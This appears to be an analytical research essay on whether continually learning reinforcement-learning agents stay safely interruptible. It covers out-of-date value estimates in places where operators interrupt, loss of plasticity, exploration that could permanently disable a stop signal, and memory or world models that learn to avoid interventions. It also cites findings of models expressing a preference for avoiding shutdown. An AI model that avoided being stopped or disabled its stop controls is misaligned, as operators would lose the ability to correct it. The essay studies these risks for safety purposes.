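Their main example uses ten small gridworlds that share the same cells but have different walls and rewards. At each step, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being switched to another world, and it is never told which one it is in. One Q-learning agent kept its learning rate at 0.1, while another gradually reduced its rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant rate earned more reward on average, because the other agent stopped adapting to the switches.

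No fixed policy is best in all ten worlds, so there are no final Q-values for an agent to reach. The 2016 proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa depend on such values. They also use the MDP and focus on optimal policies. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call both "antithetical" to the goals of continual learning.

### A world too big to learn

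A world can seem to change even if its rules are fixed. This is one consequence of the big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in a talk summarized by Amii, a Canadian research institute, in *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023). Javed argued that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with infinite data.

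Suppose delivering in the corridor earns the parcel cart 10 in dry months and 6 in wet ones, and the cart cannot tell which kind of month it is. If it averages all its experience, it values the delivery at 8 and entering the corridor at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The yard is worth 8.1, so the cart uses the yard all year. A cart that gives more weight to recent trips and occasionally tries the other route can use the corridor in dry months and the yard in wet ones, which researchers call tracking.

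A larger memory would solve the cart's problem. But Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that an agent is always smaller than the world, because the computer it runs on is part of that world. They constructed a problem in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. However, the agent's goal in that problem is to keep finding new things it can learn to predict, so the result does not show that ordinary jobs require endless learning.

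### Why the learning rate stays constant

If the learning rate is 1/n at the nth update, the agent's estimate of a reward is the plain average of all the rewards it has received. This average becomes very reliable when the reward is fixed but adapts slowly when it changes. If the reward changes after 1,000 trials, the agent needs another 9,000 trials to remove 90% of the error.

With a constant learning rate of 0.1, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 trials, about 10% of the error is left (0.9^22), no matter how long the agent has already been learning.

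With a constant learning rate, however, the estimate never settles. If a delivery earns 5 or 15 with equal probability, an estimate with a constant rate of 0.1 keeps moving around 10 with a standard deviation of about 1.1. This movement can reverse the ranking of two actions with similar values. The 2016 proofs require the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum, which excludes constant rates, so they would not cover this agent even in a world that never changed.

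At any learning rate, Q-learning ignores a halt that the cart records as its own action, so it still meets the condition that El Mhamdi and colleagues set for individual updates. But the cart's estimate for delivering in the corridor is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

### Out-of-date knowledge where the operator interrupts

The following example is a new calculation. Suppose the reward for a delivery rises from 10 to 12 on both routes, and the cart's learning rate is 0.1. Its estimate for delivering in the corridor is now 2 too low, and the cart needs 22 deliveries there to reduce the error to 0.2.

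An interrupted trip adds nothing to this estimate, because the cart records an interruption, not a delivery. If the operator interrupts 95% of visits to the corridor, 22 deliveries take about 440 visits. At 99%, they take about 2,200. The agent's knowledge is therefore most out of date in the places where the operator interrupts it more often than anywhere else.

Nobody interrupts the cart in the yard, so it soon learns that the yard route is now worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. Its estimate for entering the corridor is still close to 9, so it takes the yard, even though the corridor is worth 10.8. It then seldom enters the corridor, which further delays the correction of its estimate. An operator might conclude that the cart had learned to avoid being stopped, although its update rule ignores interruptions.

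If the reward for delivering in the corridor had instead fallen to 5, the cart would have kept entering it for too long, and the operator would have had to keep halting the cart. For an agent that is steadily improving, underestimates may be the more common problem, because its estimates rise wherever it can practice and stay low wherever somebody halts it.

The schedules in the 2016 work make this worse as the agent ages. With both constants set to 1, the agent ignores the button with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and explores with probability 1/√n. Suppose there are two actions, the operator presses the button on every visit, and after 10,000 visits the action that the agent thinks is worse becomes the better one. To try that action, the agent must ignore the button, explore and happen to pick it, which all happen together on the nth visit with probability 1/(2n). The expected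 number of trials of that action after the change reaches one after about 64,000 more visits, and five after about 220 million. In a fixed world this hardly matters, because the agent learned the action's value early on.

Designers could stop the schedule before the agent becomes fully obedient. If the operator presses the button on every visit, an agent that must correct 90% of an error within V visits has to ignore at least 22/V of the presses. The correction takes 440 visits if the agent ignores one press in 20, and 22,000 if it ignores one in 1,000. In the switching gridworlds, which change every 1,000 steps on average, an agent that the operator stopped 99% of the time would get only about 10 trials in a state between changes, even if it spent all its time there, and 35% of its error would remain. An agent with a permanent limit on compliance also falls outside Orseau and Armstrong's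 definition of safe interruptibility, which requires compliance to rise to certainty.

A neural network could reduce the problem by generalizing. A cart that has learned about the higher reward in the yard might correctly infer that corridor deliveries are worth more too. But experience from ordinary situations is least reliable in the unusual ones where operators tend to interrupt. Operators could also arrange trials in a simulator, or in the real environment with somebody ready to undo the damage.

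### When a network loses its ability to learn

A constant learning rate is enough to keep a table of Q-values adaptable, but a neural network may still become worse at learning new things after long training. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, repeating the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters learned Vietnamese more slowly after the first cycle, and one with 83 million did so after the seventh. The slowdown began later in larger models, up to the largest at 314 million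 parameters, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. They concluded that size alone is unlikely to prevent this loss of plasticity, which they also found when they trained on a fixed mixture of languages.

Reinforcement learners can lose plasticity too. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than gradual loss of plasticity.

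Some researchers are more optimistic. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most experiments use unrealistically abrupt changes and shows that networks can stay plastic when the world changes gradually. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly replaces a few little-used network units with new random ones.

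These researchers may be right about ordinary learning, but a goal update is an abrupt change. Designers could phase it in by mixing the old goal with the new one, since the same work on gradual change found that blending tasks reduces loss of plasticity. But the agent would keep pursuing part of the old goal during the transition. If loss of plasticity halved the effective learning rate to 0.05, removing 90% of an error would take 45 trials instead of 22. In a state where the operator interrupts 95% of the time, the agent would need 900 visits to get those 45 trials. Thornley's plan to shut down a badly behaved agent and retrain it also assumes that the agent can still learn.

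### Irreversible steps

The 2016 theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Experimenters often meet this assumption by resetting the environment. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) exclude such resets from the setting they want researchers to aim for. They point out that a reset can replenish resources, undo changes to the environment and rescue an agent from a bad situation. Without resets, both the agent and the people around it have to live with the consequences of its actions.

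Exploration is then a permanent risk, because an agent in a changing world has to keep trying things. In a fixed world, designers could let it explore in a safe place and have it stop exploring before release. Suppose an agent explores on 1% of its visits to a control room, picking one of 100 actions at random, and one of those actions permanently disables the stop signal. The chance per visit is 1 in 10,000, so after about 7,000 visits the agent is more likely than not to have disabled the signal, even with no motive to do so.

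A guarantee that holds in the limit doesn't help here, because the damage happens before the limit is reached. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) instead evaluates an agent with limited capacity by its average error over an infinite lifetime, which counts mistakes made during learning. But one disastrous action in a million steps barely changes that average if the agent goes on earning reward afterwards. Operators would need a bound on the probability that the agent ever takes such an action, and none of the interruption theorems provides one.

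### Safety tests that go out of date

If an agent obeys 300 out of 300 representative stop commands, its developers can be about 95% confident that it disobeys fewer than 1% of such commands. For an agent with fixed parameters, this conclusion remains useful as long as the agent meets similar situations. A continual learner may have different parameters by the next day, so the conclusion may no longer apply.

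There is reason to expect rarely used behavior to disappear. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, compared learners that train on all past tasks with learners that start afresh on each new one. Old knowledge gives a learner a head start, but becomes a hindrance if it conflicts with the present task and that task lasts long enough. They also cite a proof by Kumar and colleagues that a learner with limited computing power must keep only the information that predicts the future.

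If an agent manages its memory only to earn more reward and receives a stop command only once a year, its response to that command is an obvious thing to discard. This is an inference, since Lanzillota and colleagues did not study safety. They limit their conclusions to cases where only performance matters, and say retaining everything remains the right standard where memory matters for other reasons, which would include obedience to a stop command.

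Further training can also change behavior in a particular direction. For example, ordinary reward would gradually undo DReST training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which language models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Those results come from questionnaires, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

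In the Vietnamese experiment, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested a copy of the agent after each cycle and then discarded it, so the test did not affect the original. An operator could use a similar safeguard by copying an agent every night, giving the copy 300 stop commands in a simulator and restoring the previous day's version if the copy failed. This would detect a gradual decline in obedience, but it would come too late if the agent changed and did irreversible damage on the same day. Restoring an old version would also erase what the agent had learned since.

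### Interruptions that enter memory and world models

Even if interruptions never affect an agent's Q-values, the agent can learn from them in other parts of its system. Conrad and colleagues tested this in simulation by taking the network's memory from a drone that had just been overridden and putting it into an identical drone that had not, leaving the second drone's position and observations unchanged. The second drone's later collision rate rose by 4.6%. Since the transplanted memory was the only difference, the override must have caused some of its harm through memory.

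Long overrides did more damage than short ones. The researchers flew each mission once with overrides and once without. With four overrides of five steps each, the drone failed only on the overridden flight in about 30% of pairs. With a single override of 20 steps, this rose to about 48%. Clearing the memory after an override raised the collision rate, because it also erased useful information. The researchers had finished training the networks before these tests, so the results show how an interruption affects later behavior but not what a continual learner would learn from it.

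A world model can also learn to predict interruptions. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a robot hand whose model estimates the chance that a person will intervene in each state. The designers used this estimate to adjust the policy directly rather than subtracting it from the reward, because subtracting it would have spread its errors through every later value estimate. The hand therefore learns to avoid interventions even though its reward includes no penalty for predicted ones.

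This is useful for a robot hand, because people intervene when it is about to make a mistake. But the same design would teach an agent to avoid a stop button. Designers would not find this problem by checking the update rule for Q-values, so they would have to examine everything that influences the agent's choices, including its memory and any model it plans with.

### An experiment nobody has run

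No published experiment appears to have tested whether a continual learner comes to avoid interruption or shutdown. The language models that Biyani and colleagues tested never learned from being stopped. Robotics researchers override robots that are still learning, but they do it to teach the robots a task. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that a lifelong learning agent should have, and none concerns an operator's ability to stop or correct it. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in a single agent, so an ideal subject for such an experiment does not yet exist.

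A small version would still be easy to run. Researchers could put Q-learning agents with a constant learning rate of 0.1 in the ten switching gridworlds and halt them on 0%, 50%, 95% or 99% of their visits to one cell. They would record each halt as the agent's own action and compare how often the agents went to that cell. If the agents interrupted more often avoided the cell only after its value had risen, out-of-date estimates would be the likely cause. If they also avoided it when its value had stayed the same, interruptions would probably be affecting the estimates in some other way.

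The researchers would need to choose their measure carefully. Leike and colleagues scored agents in their off-switch test only on the episodes without interruptions, and warned that this score can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. A continual learner with a memory might well learn its operator's habits and so predict interruptions.

### Why constant learning could make correction easier

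There is also a good case that an agent that never stops learning is easier to correct. Suppose designers discover after 1,000 trials that they have been rewarding the wrong thing. Once they fix the reward, an agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1 removes 90% of the error in 22 trials, whereas one that averages all its experience needs 9,000. A model with fixed parameters will repeat the mistake until somebody retrains it.

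Continual learners can also learn from the operator's interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a module that monitors a robot's estimated progress and takes over when the situation seems to be getting worse. The module steers the robot toward a better situation and adds the experience to the robot's training data, so the robot can learn from the recovery. A person can still take over when the module fails. Such corrections could be small and frequent, and no single one would have to be perfect.

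Small corrections would also give an agent less reason to disable the operator's controls than a single, permanent change of goal would, because the agent expects to lose only a little reward from each one. But a planning agent could add up the losses it expects from all future corrections, so this advantage is greatest for agents that don't plan far ahead.

An agent that learns a correction quickly can also unlearn it quickly. After 22 trials that contradict it, the correction has only about 10% of its original influence on the estimate. The operator therefore has to change the reward itself or keep repeating the correction, but ordinary rewards will usually be far more frequent than the operator's interventions. Fast learning also helps only if the agent keeps receiving the evidence that would correct it.
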